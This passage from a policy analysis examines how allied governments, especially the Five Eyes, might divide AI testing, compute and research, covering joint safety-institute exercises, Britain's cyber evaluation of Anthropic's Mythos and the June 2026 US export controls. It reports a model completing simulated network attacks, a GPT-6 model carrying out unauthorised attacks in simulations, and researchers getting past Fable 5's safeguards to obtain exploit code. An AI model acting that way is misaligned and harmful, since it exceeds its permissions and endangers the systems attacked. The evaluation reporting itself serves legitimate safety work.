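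Most of the settings made little difference. Doubling one model's text allowance, for example, produced almost no extra successes. Faults in the tests mattered more. A keyword search found signs of a technical fault in 40 percent of one model's failed attempts on one set of puzzles, and in 13 percent of the other model's. One puzzle's instructions gave the wrong name for a file, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. Any institute that used the puzzle without checking it would have underrated the model in the same way.

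The American role shrank over the three exercises. The United States helped lead the first and contributed to the cybersecurity part of the second, but did not take part in the third. Its partners still used American code to run one set of hacking puzzles. Allies can keep using published code after the country that wrote it stops taking part, although somebody else then has to maintain it.

The third exercise showed that agents can mishandle sensitive data even when nobody attacks them, so Singapore and South Korea ran their own smaller test of leaks during ordinary tasks. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) describes the test.

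Most of the models in these exercises were free to download, so access was rarely an obstacle. Developers decide who may test their unreleased models, and the institutes' access to those is far less equal.

### What can each institute do?

Britain's AI Security Institute is one of the largest and best funded of its kind in the world. The institute says it has £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff, priority use of public supercomputers, and access to leading models before their release. In October 2026 the government announced another £120 million for it, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

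CAISI was due to receive about $10 million in 2026, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), so Britain spends roughly nine times as much on its institute. This probably understates what the United States can do, because other American agencies also have AI expertise and the leading developers are American companies subject to American law.

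The British institute also has the clearest links to classified work. It has hired from the intelligence agencies, its interim director used to be a senior AI officer at GCHQ, and it works with national security agencies to prepare for new threats. In Canada, the signals agency, CSE, has some of this expertise itself. Its Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2026) wrote that it participates in Project Glasswing, a cybersecurity programme that the American developer Anthropic announced alongside its Mythos model. The Centre did not say whether participating gave it access to the model.

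The joint exercises are the best guide to what the other institutes can do.

| Country | Part in the joint exercises | Other capacity |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Helped run the first; led cybersecurity in the third | Tests unreleased models; staff from the intelligence agencies |
| United States | Helped run the first; smaller role since | Home of the leading developers; publishes testing code |
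| Canada | Reviewed Cantonese and Farsi; analysed cybersecurity results | Signals agency takes part in Project Glasswing |
| Australia | Repeated the Mandarin tests; ran cybersecurity tests in the third | Opened an AI security centre in 2026 |
| Japan | Helped lead the second; translated cybersecurity tests | A national research centre wrote some of the questions |
| South Korea | Translated cybersecurity tests; studied the effect of model size | Ran a follow-up test with Singapore |
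| Singapore | Helped run the first; led the multilingual work in the second and third | Maintains its own testing software |

This can change quickly, as it did in Australia. For the second exercise, Australia drew on researchers from Data61, part of the national science agency CSIRO, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). Australia has since opened a dedicated centre, after a senior official from the British institute visited to advise.

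Britain's lead depends on the cooperation of private companies. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the institute cannot compel a developer to hand over a model, and they think its access has been under threat. Developers do not tell the institute how they train their best models. Signals collection is different, because an agency with a well-placed aerial can listen to a ship without its permission.

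### What did Britain's test of Mythos give its allies?

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. The British institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive the model for safety testing, according to the New York Times. The institute published its findings six days after the announcement.

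The AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos Preview in two ways. In the first kind of test, a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos solved 73 percent of the expert-level problems, which no model could solve before April 2025, according to the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

The second was a simulated attack on a company's network, with 32 steps that would take a skilled person about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to complete the whole attack, which it did in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. Mythos failed a separate simulation involving industrial equipment. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that the institute tested a newer version a month later, which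 completed the network attack in six of ten attempts and the industrial one in three.

The simulated networks had no defenders, and setting off alarms did not count against the model. The institute therefore concluded that Mythos could attack small, poorly protected systems, but it could not say how the model would do against well-defended ones.

For other allied governments, the published report was roughly what the signals agencies call end product. They could read the conclusions, but without the model they could not repeat the test, try harder attacks or look for dangers that mattered mainly to them. Allies outside the United States had no equivalent of the raw traffic that NSA and GCHQ exchanged. But the institute keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain agencies and companies, so some governments may have received more than the public did.

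Liz Kendall, Britain's technology secretary, told reporters that many countries were "extremely interested" in learning from the institute, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). She offered them advice on method, in the form of the guide that the network completed in July. The guide could help other governments build their own testing teams, but it would not give those teams access to the next model like Mythos.

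Access can also end suddenly. In June 2026, American export controls on two newer Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, led the company to shut them off for everyone, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. Britain's institute still tests new models, however. In September it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models (AI Security Institute).

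### What have the Five Eyes agreed to do about AI?

On 22 June 2026 the heads of the Five Eyes cyber security agencies published a joint statement on frontier AI. Five of the six signatories lead parts of the signals agencies, and the sixth came from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The signatories warned that frontier models would transform both attack and defence within months, and addressed the warning mainly to business leaders.

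The signatories advised companies to disconnect systems that do not need to be online, install security updates faster, replace outdated equipment, control who has access, and rehearse for a breach. They wrote that these actions were not new but had become more urgent. They gave no country the job of testing models, finding software flaws or warning the others.

Two days later Canada's cyber centre issued its own statement for Canadian companies. It repeated much of the advice the agencies had agreed on and linked to Canadian guidance and alerts. This is parallel work, and sensible enough, since a Canadian power company is more likely to act on a warning from its own government than on one from Australia's.

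The five countries' home affairs and security ministers met in Sydney on 25 and 26 August. Their communiqué, Five Country Ministerial (2026), has three short paragraphs on AI and national security. The ministers promised to work more closely with industry, including on "timely access to frontier models". They discussed which model characteristics might call for extra government scrutiny. They also exchanged lessons from exercises in which each country had rehearsed its response to an AI emergency.

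The communiqué does not assign tasks to any of the five countries. The discussion of scrutiny could still matter later, because governments would need to agree on which models to examine before they could divide the work. But the ministers recorded only that they had discussed the question, and gave no answer. Their earlier Five Country Ministerial (2024) communiqué also had a section on AI's risks.

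When the five governments speak together publicly about AI, they offer advice and promise to consult. Their public statements are weak evidence of whether they have assigned AI work to one another, because the signals agencies kept their own assignments secret. The agencies could have a similar understanding about AI that no outsider knows of.

Britain also has agreements with individual allies. Kendall (2026) listed several in *Rebuilding Britain for the new world*, a speech at a London defence institute. A partnership with Canada includes joint work on AI security, and one with Japan covers AI, cybersecurity and data. Britain has a technology agreement with France and a "Tech Prosperity Deal" with the United States. Its science partnership with Germany includes a £6 million project on quantum technology rather than AI.

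Kendall gave each agreement only about a sentence, too little to show who does what under it. "Joint work on AI security" could mean a lasting division of work between London and Ottawa, or two teams that talk once a month. She did not describe any ally supplying another with compute. AUKUS, the defence pact between Australia, Britain and the United States, also covers military uses of AI, so its members could have assigned work to one another under it.

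### How much specialization is there, and did anyone plan it?

The institutes specialize somewhat in testing, and they planned this for each exercise. Britain ran the cybersecurity tests in the second exercise and led that work in the third. Singapore had a leading role in the multilingual work both times. Two exercises are not many, but they may be the start of a regular pattern. Much of the division between NSA and GCHQ also developed informally.

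However, the institutes have not committed to continue. If Canada left the network, the next exercise might have to omit Farsi, but the other members would lose little else. No institute appears to have closed a team or cancelled a project because a partner was doing the work.

Several governments have duplicated AI work instead of dividing it. Australia opened its own centre after taking British advice. Canada's cyber centre works with AI companies directly instead of leaving that to Britain. The five countries each held their own emergency exercise before comparing results. This duplication costs money, but the work is still at an early stage, and the 2024 exercise showed how easily a single tester can make mistakes.

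Britain's role as a tester of unreleased models is the only significant specialization. The British government wanted this role. Kendall said in her speech that Britain should build "complementary strengths" and become an "indispensable partner", and the institute's budget is consistent with that aim. Britain got the role by hiring good people early and earning the developers' trust. Its allies did not assign it the role or agree to do something else in return, and in April 2026 Anthropic decided which governments could test Mythos.

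## How could AI research, evaluation and compute be divided among allies?

Allies could divide data centres and some kinds of AI testing roughly as the Five Eyes divide signals collection. They have less reason to divide research, because results spread quickly and researchers change jobs. Most published proposals concern a larger bargain, in which American companies build the frontier models and allied countries supply electricity, sites, chipmaking machinery or customers. Most of these proposals accept that this would leave the allies dependent on the United States.

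### When does dividing the work pay?

The intelligence record suggests four conditions for dividing work successfully among allies. No agency has published such a list, so these are inferred from cases where a division seems to have worked and a few where it did not.

A partner needs an advantage that the others cannot easily copy, such as Britain's cable landings or Australia's Indonesian linguists. Such an advantage can fade, as New Zealand's did with its satellite dishes at Waihopai.

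The work also has to be divisible. Interception at Waiouru was easy to separate from analysis in Melbourne, but codebreaking was harder to split because some cipher systems were technically related.

Allies that divide work need to be able to share the results easily, and secrecy can make that hard even when telecommunications are good. NSA had this problem before it set up TICKETWINDOW to share its most sensitive traffic.

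Finally, an ally has to be able to check what it receives. NSA and GCHQ could do this because they exchanged raw traffic. In the first joint AI test, Singapore's software problem came to light only because two other institutes ran the same questions.

An ally may still accept a result it cannot check if it would otherwise have none, as Norway probably did with some German reports in Afghanistan.

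| Condition | Compute | Evaluation | Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage is hard to copy | Yes for chipmaking; for a few years for data-centre sites | Yes for secrets and languages, but developers control access to models | Rarely, because people move |
| Work comes apart | Easily for running models, at a cost for training one | Yes, by language, subject or stage | Often, if the teams have similar models and chips |
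| Results are cheap to pass on | Yes, over a network | Yes, unless the evidence is secret | Yes, even to countries that contributed nothing |
| Receiver can check | Partly; tampering is hard to detect | Only with access to the model | Yes, with enough compute |

### Where would the data centres go?

*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a paper from the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, models the finances of a hypothetical 100-megawatt data centre in ten countries. It finds that avoiding delays matters more than cheap electricity. A one-year delay would cost an American data centre about $550 million of its roughly $10 billion lifetime value, while doubling electricity prices would cost it $441 million. Computing equipment makes up about 80 percent of the upfront cost, and its price is similar around the world.

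By their estimates, a large project takes about 24 months from approval to first operation in the United States, 34 in Britain, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. These are rough medians, and individual projects vary widely.

A country that can build quickly therefore has something to offer its allies, but its advantage may not last, because much of the delay elsewhere comes from permits and queues for a grid connection, which governments can shorten. Britain, for example, hopes to cut up to five years from the wait for a grid connection in special zones. If American projects took a year longer, the United States would fall from second place in the model to fifth, behind the United Arab Emirates, Finland, Canada and India. Chipmaking is much harder to copy than fast construction, and the most sophisticated equipment for it comes from Japan, the Netherlands and the United States.

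Running a finished model for many users is easy to split across sites because each request is separate, but training a new model is harder to split because the chips have to exchange data constantly. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, cites an experiment in which a small model was 1.7 to 2.3 times slower to train across separate sites. The experiment dates from 2022, so the slowdown may be smaller now.

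If Germany's new AI institute needs chips to test downloadable models, it could rent them in Finland, where projects start sooner, and receive the results over a network. Its staff could repeat a sample of the tests in Germany to check that the Finnish machines had worked properly.

The arrangement would work less well for a secret military model, because a foreign operator might copy the data or tamper with the model. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, cite these risks as reasons to avoid foreign-owned compute, though they think better hardware security could change this.

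A country also does not control everything that happens in a data centre on its soil. If an American company owns the building, the host country can tax, inspect and regulate it. But Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out that the host does not automatically control the models inside, and that a local copy soon falls behind if the developer stops updating it.

### Who is in a position to test a model?

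Some governments know things that others cannot easily learn. The joint exercises showed this for languages, and it is also true of classified weapons research and power grid control systems. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside checks on AI companies, governments often specialise in risks that fit their national priorities and security expertise. It puts the number of people working full-time on safety evaluations of frontier AI at probably only a few hundred. With so few testers, ten institutes can hardly each staff a team for every risk.

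Testing whether an AI model gives real help with designing a nuclear bomb is the clearest example of work that allies could divide. A tester can judge the model's answers only by knowing the correct ones, which are secret. Among the Five Eyes, only the United States and Britain have nuclear weapons, and Canada could not copy their knowledge. Allies can run this test separately from a test of hacking skills because neither depends on the other, and the testers can report their conclusion in one sentence.

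But Canada could not check the conclusion, because the questions and the model's answers would be too dangerous to share. Both countries could partly address this by running a harmless test together first, as three members of the institutes' network did before their cybersecurity tests in 2025. Canada could then at least judge whether the testers were competent.

In *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, Thurnherr (2025) argues that the British and American institutes would benefit from sharing some categories of information with the other members of the network, but should withhold others and decide on some case by case.

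An institute's expertise is of little use if it cannot get access to the model it wants to test. Besides the American government, Anthropic at first gave Mythos to 12 partners, mainly American technology companies and banks, and to more than 40 other organisations, according to Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026). Even an institute with access may be unable to make a company strengthen its safeguards or submit to more testing, as Tech Policy Press' *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* points out. If two governments agreed that one of them would test for biological risks, a developer could still refuse to give that government the model. A lasting division would therefore need either the developers' consent or laws that require access, and American laws would be the most useful.

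### Why is research the hardest to divide?

Suppose a team in Montreal finds a way to tell from a model's internal activity when it is about to deceive its user. Researchers in London could try the method on a downloadable model the next day, and so could researchers in a country that had contributed nothing. The team's leader might take her next idea to a company in California. Canada would not control this research the way Britain controls access to the cables that land in Cornwall.

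Abecassis and colleagues say that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. They take this as a sign that those countries could attract many researchers home. But a Canadian working in San Francisco would count towards the 87, so the figure is also evidence of how easily researchers leave.

Secret research would be easier to keep within an alliance, but harder to share and check. Some research also requires a frontier model or a lot of compute. According to the Carnegie Endowment paper, joint safety research would mainly involve countries with well-resourced institutes, such as the United States and Britain. For most other research, allies would gain more from telling each other what they are working on than from assigning fields. NSA and GCHQ did much the same when they exchanged proposals for eliminating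 duplication in codebreaking.

### Could allies trade sites and machinery for American models?

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, has written several of the most detailed proposals. He and three co-authors describe the American side in the Foundation for American Innovation's *An Allied World on the American AI Stack* (2026). The US government would help American companies form groups to sell the "stack" (everything from chips to models and applications), use diplomacy to encourage demand, and provide finance where capital is short.

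Treaty allies would be among the main customers. They would provide demand, support American standards, and depend on American suppliers for much of their AI. The authors concede that the American lead is narrowing, and that companies left to themselves may prefer more profitable customers to strategically important ones.

Leicht, in *Import Imperatives*, takes the buyers' side. He thinks middle powers are very unlikely to build frontier models and should negotiate national agreements with several foreign developers. He distinguishes three dangers:

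- **Higher prices.** A buyer can resist these by staying able to switch suppliers.
- **Rationing.** A supplier may redirect scarce computing power to other uses. Buyers can spread their purchases, but they cannot stockpile AI for a shortage.
- **A complete cut-off.** Leicht suggests secure domestic data centres for national security work, and a less capable developer such as France's Mistral as a shared fallback for European allies.

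He admits that no country can remove the last danger entirely, since running a whole economy on its own models would bankrupt it.

An ally would have more bargaining power if it had something the developers needed. In a June 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, Leicht proposed that a middle power build data centres quickly and offer the capacity to American companies. In return, the companies would sell that country any model they sold in the United States. He would have the country sign agreements with the companies instead of the US government, so that firms with large investments abroad would lobby against cutting off access. He accepts that the United States would still have more leverage.

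Under the export controls of June 2026, Anthropic switched off the affected models for everyone. It could therefore have kept a promise of equal access and still left the ally with nothing.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues propose a broader version in which the United States would lead a loose network of democracies. Canada would offer hydroelectric power, northern Europe a cool climate and renewable energy, and Australia solar power. Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan would supply chips or the machinery to make them, and Britain and Canada would contribute research.

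This is the only one of these proposals in which the United States clearly needs its allies too, because it faces shortages of grid capacity and growing opposition to data centres at home. Even so, the proposal calls American technology, capital and leadership indispensable. It describes allied worries about American reliability as understandable, and warns that tariffs or capricious diplomacy could disrupt the network.

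Scott and Pan (2026) think allies will resist an all-American AI stack for fear of a "kill switch". In *Allies and partners*, a brief for the Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, they propose combining American products with allied ones, such as chips, memory and open models. They concede that many partners are sceptical of American intentions.

Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported that the White House was judging allies by how they could help the United States win the AI race. That might favour a country with spare electricity, but its standing could fall once the United States found electricity elsewhere.

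These proposals agree that allies should build on American AI, but they are less independent than they look. Sam Winter-Levy co-wrote both the export paper and *The Compute Coalition*, and Leicht works at the same think tank.

### What would a joint project led by the United States look like?

Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, looks beyond trade and explores a public-private project in which the United States and its allies would train frontier models together. The United States would contribute its AI companies, chip designers and security agencies. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan would contribute their roles in the chip supply chain, and Britain and Canada would contribute their researchers and their long record of sharing intelligence with the United States. The members would share the cost, which could reach hundreds of billions of dollars.

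The governments would start with a pilot. They would commit in advance to buying the next generation of chips, build a cluster, and train a model, with tests before, during and after the training run. If the pilot succeeded, they would repeat the process with newer chips and eventually bring in private developers.

Members could use the finished model over a network, or licensed organisations in each country could receive copies to run and adapt. Copies would let allies test the model themselves and keep using it after a quarrel. Stored raw traffic gave NSA and GCHQ similar independence.

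Belfield expects the United States to make most of the decisions, have the greatest access and host the clusters. Allies could voice concerns and withdraw, though an ally that left would presumably struggle to recover its share of a data centre in the United States. He also lists cheap energy in Canada, France and Scandinavia among the allied contributions, but French power stations cannot supply clusters in the United States.

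He compares the project with a private one and a purely national one on seven qualities. He ranks it first on five, including safety and legitimacy, second on security and last on feasibility. These are his own judgements from 2024, before the recent disputes between Washington and its allies.

He concedes that the project would concentrate power, perhaps by replacing four frontier developers with one. A footnote cites a discouraging precedent, the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Britain and Canada gave it research and scientists but had no say in its decisions, and after the war the Americans denied them access to the bomb.

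### What could middle powers do together?

*Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race*, a 2026 commentary by three guest writers for RUSI, a London defence institute, proposes a partnership between Britain and Canada on putting AI to use. The partnership would have five parts: a joint fund for military AI, shared purchasing and standards, joint testing, shared military trials, and staff exchanges.

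Most of this is joint work. The clearest division is in testing, where Canada would use the expertise of Britain's AI Security Institute instead of duplicating it. Canada would bring its research institutes in Montreal, Toronto and Edmonton, a £1.1 billion compute programme and a growing defence budget. Britain would bring its testers, its universities and Google DeepMind, which is based in London but has an American owner.

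The paper concedes that both countries have struggled to turn good research into practical use and are too small to match the United States or China. The hope is to add allies in Europe and Asia later.

Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) compares four options, one of which is for a country to specialise in one or two parts of the AI supply chain and use that position to bargain for long-term access to models. The standard example is the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. But nobody knows which companies will matter as much in the 2030s, and a foreign buyer may take over a promising one early. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, which Chatham House now considers a major strategic loss for Britain.

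Countries can also pool their resources by buying compute, funding research and negotiating with developers as a group. Each would depend on the others to keep to the common position. The European Union has gone furthest with this approach, but Chatham House concedes that the EU will not lead in frontier AI and that its members still rely heavily on American cloud companies.

A country can get access to advanced AI models faster by aligning with one superpower. The United Arab Emirates contributed money, energy and a useful location to Stargate, an American data-centre project, and received access to advanced models. But a country that does this has little protection if the superpower changes its mind, so Chatham House advises such countries to keep enough experts at home to evaluate foreign systems.

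The remaining option is to hedge by combining several foreign suppliers with a few domestic strengths, as Japan does. This takes a lot of technical skill and can make every supplier suspicious.

Britain specialises in testing models, a role that does not fit neatly into any of these options. Developers value the results but could still build and sell their models without them, whereas chipmakers could not replace ASML so easily.

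### Could each ally test for a different danger?

No government appears to have published a plan that makes each ally responsible for its own class of AI risk. Such a plan might make the United States and Britain responsible for risks involving nuclear knowledge, Britain for hacking, and Singapore for fraud in Asian languages. Parts of it would only formalise what the institutes already do.

The closest proposals to dividing AI work among allies are about sharing results. Scott and Pan want the United States and Britain to share their evaluation findings with other countries, and suggest the Five Eyes as one channel, but they do not say which country should test for what. In April 2026, Britain announced that it would work on AI security with countries including France, Germany and Canada, according to Reuters.

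Many governments are building their own capacity. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* reports that Germany, Brazil and Israel have set up institutes since the network began, and the United States has run a classified testing process since June. The European Commission published a plan in July to strengthen its evaluation work and arrange secure access to advanced models, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*.

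Splitting the work by type of danger would also be difficult, because a jailbreak that makes a model help with hacking may also work for biological weapons. The hacking specialists would have to tell the biology specialists at once, which means sharing the kind of sensitive method that institutes prefer to withhold.

### Should middle powers build one shared model instead?

Some writers think that specialised roles would leave middle powers too weak and that these countries should instead build a frontier model together. Each country would still contribute something different, but they would own the model jointly.

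Abecassis and colleagues, a group of 29 that includes the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, propose pooling compute, researchers and data. The project would have fewer main facilities than member countries, so that enough talented people worked in one place. The group thinks careful technical choices would let the project reach the frontier without matching American spending, but concedes that it would need much more investment over time and would still rely on American chips.

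By the group's own figures, the G7 countries other than the United States had about 7 percent as much AI compute as the United States in October 2025, so they would start far behind. The group also counted on Europe having five "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 AI chips each by 2027. In June 2026, Phillips-Robins and colleagues reported that construction had not begun on any of them.

Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, puts the cost at about $500 billion over four years. More than half would pay for about three million advanced chips and the buildings to house them. Staff would cost $65 billion, and subsidies and payments to keep voters' support would cost $80 billion. He warns that his figures might be far off. The total averages about $125 billion a year, while Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* projects that five American technology companies will invest more than $700 billion in 2026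 alone.

Leicht would build the core from the European Union, Canada and Australia. Europe would supply most of the money, Canada would supply researchers, and both Canada and Australia would provide sites. He would also invite Britain, Japan and South Korea, but doubts that they would reliably join, because they value their ties to Washington too much.

The project would need American chips throughout and American coding agents at the start. If Washington blocked the chips, members would threaten to withhold ASML's machines and other supplies. This would use up leverage they could otherwise trade for access, and the United States could still try to buy off one member at a time. Leicht had recommended a weaker model as a fallback in *Import Imperatives*, but in *The Moonshot* he argues that a second-best model would be little help if Washington kept the best ones to itself.

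Leicht predicts that governments will not build the project. A blogger replied in *The Future's Not Set* (guywj) that Leicht's essay risks becoming a case for doing nothing. The objection is fair, although Leicht does recommend access deals in the meantime.

### Or should they concentrate on using AI?

*The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) argues that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. The RUSI paper also argues that a model near the frontier is good enough for most purposes. A shipyard, for example, gains more from a decent model its staff use every day than from an excellent one they ignore. Brookings recommends concentrating on critical and regulated uses, where security and legal control matter more than cost.

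In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht argues that safety advocates in middle powers should stop trying to influence how frontier models are developed and instead prepare their own societies for misuse and economic disruption. His argument also weighs against spending scarce expertise on specialised research or testing. Britain's access to Mythos is some evidence against his view, since a middle power examined a frontier model before the public could use it. But few other countries have tried to build an institute on Britain's scale.

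Adoption's clear advantage over the other plans is that a health ministry can start using AI before allies agree on who does what, and the skills its staff gain stay in the country. But adoption still involves a division of labour. A country that uses AI widely but builds none relies on someone else to build it, usually an American company, and the more successfully it adopts AI, the more it would lose if access stopped.

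## Would depending on one another for AI make allies trust each other more?

Working together on AI would probably give allies more confidence in each other's skill and honesty. It would do less to assure them that a partner will keep supplying them, because that depends on what the partner would lose by stopping. In June 2026 the United States cut off all foreigners, including its closest allies, from two of the most capable AI models. None of those allies is known to have made the United States lose much by it.

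### What does it mean to trust a partner?

Trust can mean confidence that a partner is competent and honest, or confidence that it will not cut you off. The American and British institutes gained some of the first kind in 2024, when they compared logs with Singapore and traced its low score to a software problem. A country can have one kind without the other. After 1985 New Zealand had no particular reason to doubt American intelligence assessments, but it stopped getting most of them.

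Shared work builds confidence in a partner's competence. An institute that has checked a partner's results twenty times knows roughly how often the partner makes mistakes. Past deliveries are a poorer guide to whether a partner will keep supplying, because even a partner that has delivered steadily for twenty years may not yet have had a reason to stop.

### Why might dependence keep allies together?

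In a 1983 paper on credible commitments, the economist Oliver Williamson argued that two firms can make their commitments to each other credible if each invests in equipment that is useful only for trading with the other. Each then has something to lose if the trade ends, so neither has to rely on the other's goodwill. Williamson compared this to medieval kings, who sometimes exchanged hostages to guarantee a treaty.

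The GCHQ assets that existed only to serve NSA's needs were a hostage of this kind. NSA gave Britain a smaller one by funding British facilities.

Williamson added that a good hostage is valuable to the side that gives it but of little use to the side that holds it, because the holder might otherwise be tempted to keep it. By this standard, an American data centre in an allied country is an imperfect hostage, since the host government could seize it and run its own models there. The American company would take that risk into account before building.

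Personal ties may also bind allies. The Dutch researcher Pepijn Tuinier interviewed intelligence practitioners about cooperation in the European Union and found that their social relations and trust in one another, along with calculations of national interest, help explain how much they share. This fits the record of the Five Eyes, where much of the division of effort between NSA and GCHQ grew out of personal contact, and NSA staff reportedly softened their own government's ban on New Zealand.

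AI officials have less room than signals officers to help allies at their own discretion. An NSA officer who wanted to help New Zealand could interpret a sharing rule generously, but an American official at CAISI who wants to help a British colleague cannot hand over a private company's model, especially if the company faces prosecution for allowing it.

### How much does future exchange have to be worth?

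The theory of repeated games gives a condition for cooperation to last. Suppose two allies exchange something every round, say once a month. Each gets a benefit *v* per round beyond what it could get alone. Either could break the arrangement for a one-time gain *g*, but the other would then never deal with it again.

Future rounds count for less than the present one, by a factor δ between 0 and 1. The factor is low if a government is impatient, or if it expects the partnership to end soon anyway. An ally that breaks the arrangement loses *v*δ in the next round, *v*δ² in the one after, and so on. These losses add up to *v*δ/(1 − δ), so cooperation holds if

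*v*δ/(1 − δ) ≥ *g*

With *v* = 1 and δ = 0.9, the threshold is 9, so an ally will keep cooperating unless breaking the arrangement is worth more than nine rounds of exchange. If it can replace 80 percent of the value by itself, *v* falls to 0.2 and the threshold to 1.8, so a much smaller gain from breaking the arrangement is enough to make it leave.

Backups such as domestic data centres and a passable model therefore limit the harm to an ally when a partner cuts it off, but they also give the ally less reason to keep its side of the bargain. This applies to each ally separately, and in AI the United States is the more worrying case. If it can replace most of what an ally contributes, it has little to lose by ending the exchange, however much the ally depends on the exchange.

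Two other changes to the numbers matter about as much as a backup does. If a government cares half as much about each round as about the one before it (δ = 0.5), the threshold falls to 1 even with no backup. The threshold of 9 also assumes that the injured partner never comes back. If it resumes the exchange after sitting out two rounds, the other side loses only 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71, so customers who return as soon as a supplier lets them are a weak deterrent.

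These figures are illustrative, because nobody has measured *v* or *g* for an AI partnership. The model also assumes that a government weighs what it would lose before it acts.

### When does dependence become leverage?

In a 2019 article, political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman described how states can exploit dependence, a practice they called "weaponized interdependence". Global networks for money and data tend to run through a few hubs, and a state with legal power over a hub can watch what passes through it or shut others out. For example, the NSA collected foreigners' messages from American internet companies, and in 2012 SWIFT, the Belgian company through which banks send each other payment instructions, disconnected Iranian banks under pressure from American and European governments.

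Everyone gains from using such a network, but only a few states can cut others off from it, so those states hold all of what Williamson calls hostages.

Frontier AI fits this description unusually well. The leading developers are few and mostly American, and their customers use the models over a network, so a company can withdraw a model within hours. Alternatives are also limited. The research firm Epoch AI estimates that the United States and China control roughly 90 percent of the world's AI computing infrastructure (cited in Nolan 2026, *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*).

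Chatham House warned on 3 June 2026 that siding with a superpower would not guarantee a country access to the best AI models in a crisis, and the United States' actions nine days later confirmed this.

### What did the United States order in June 2026?

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defending computer systems.

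On Friday 12 June Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. His letter threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times. The order applied worldwide, including to foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees.

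The US government's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order concerned foreigners, but the company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including a Chinese one, could find the same flaws. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test the safeguards before the launch, but under the order its foreign staff could no longer use the model.

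Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two legal powers Lutnick relied on. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows temporary controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other power comes from a regulation that lets the Commerce Department tell a particular company that it needs a licence when exports might otherwise reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

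Both were legally questionable. The department had never treated an AI model itself as controlled technology, and in three published opinions between 2009 and 2014 it had said that using software remotely does not count as an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some lawmakers thought it had none. The regulation is about a handful of hostile countries, but the order covered citizens of every country except the United States.

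An American software company with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. In the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), members of Congress demanded the order's legal and factual basis and asked whether the department had consulted other agencies and given public notice. These legal doubts did not immediately help the allies, because Anthropic complied within hours and the government lifted the controls while the case was pending.

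### Which allies lost access, and when did they get it back?

The order cut off all the allies, including countries that share intelligence with the United States or have defence treaties with it, according to Al Jazeera's *US export ban on Anthropic’s AI models further strains alliances* (2026). A British member of parliament said that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost access to Fable 5. The European Union had spent weeks negotiating for access to Mythos and lost it within days of Anthropic's offer, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

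| From | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The public, worldwide | Selected partners |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | American organisations on a government list |
| 1 July | The public, worldwide | American organisations first; talks continued about foreign partners |

On 26 June, Lutnick eased the controls with a second letter that let listed organisations and their foreign employees use Mythos 5. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after 18 days. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases.

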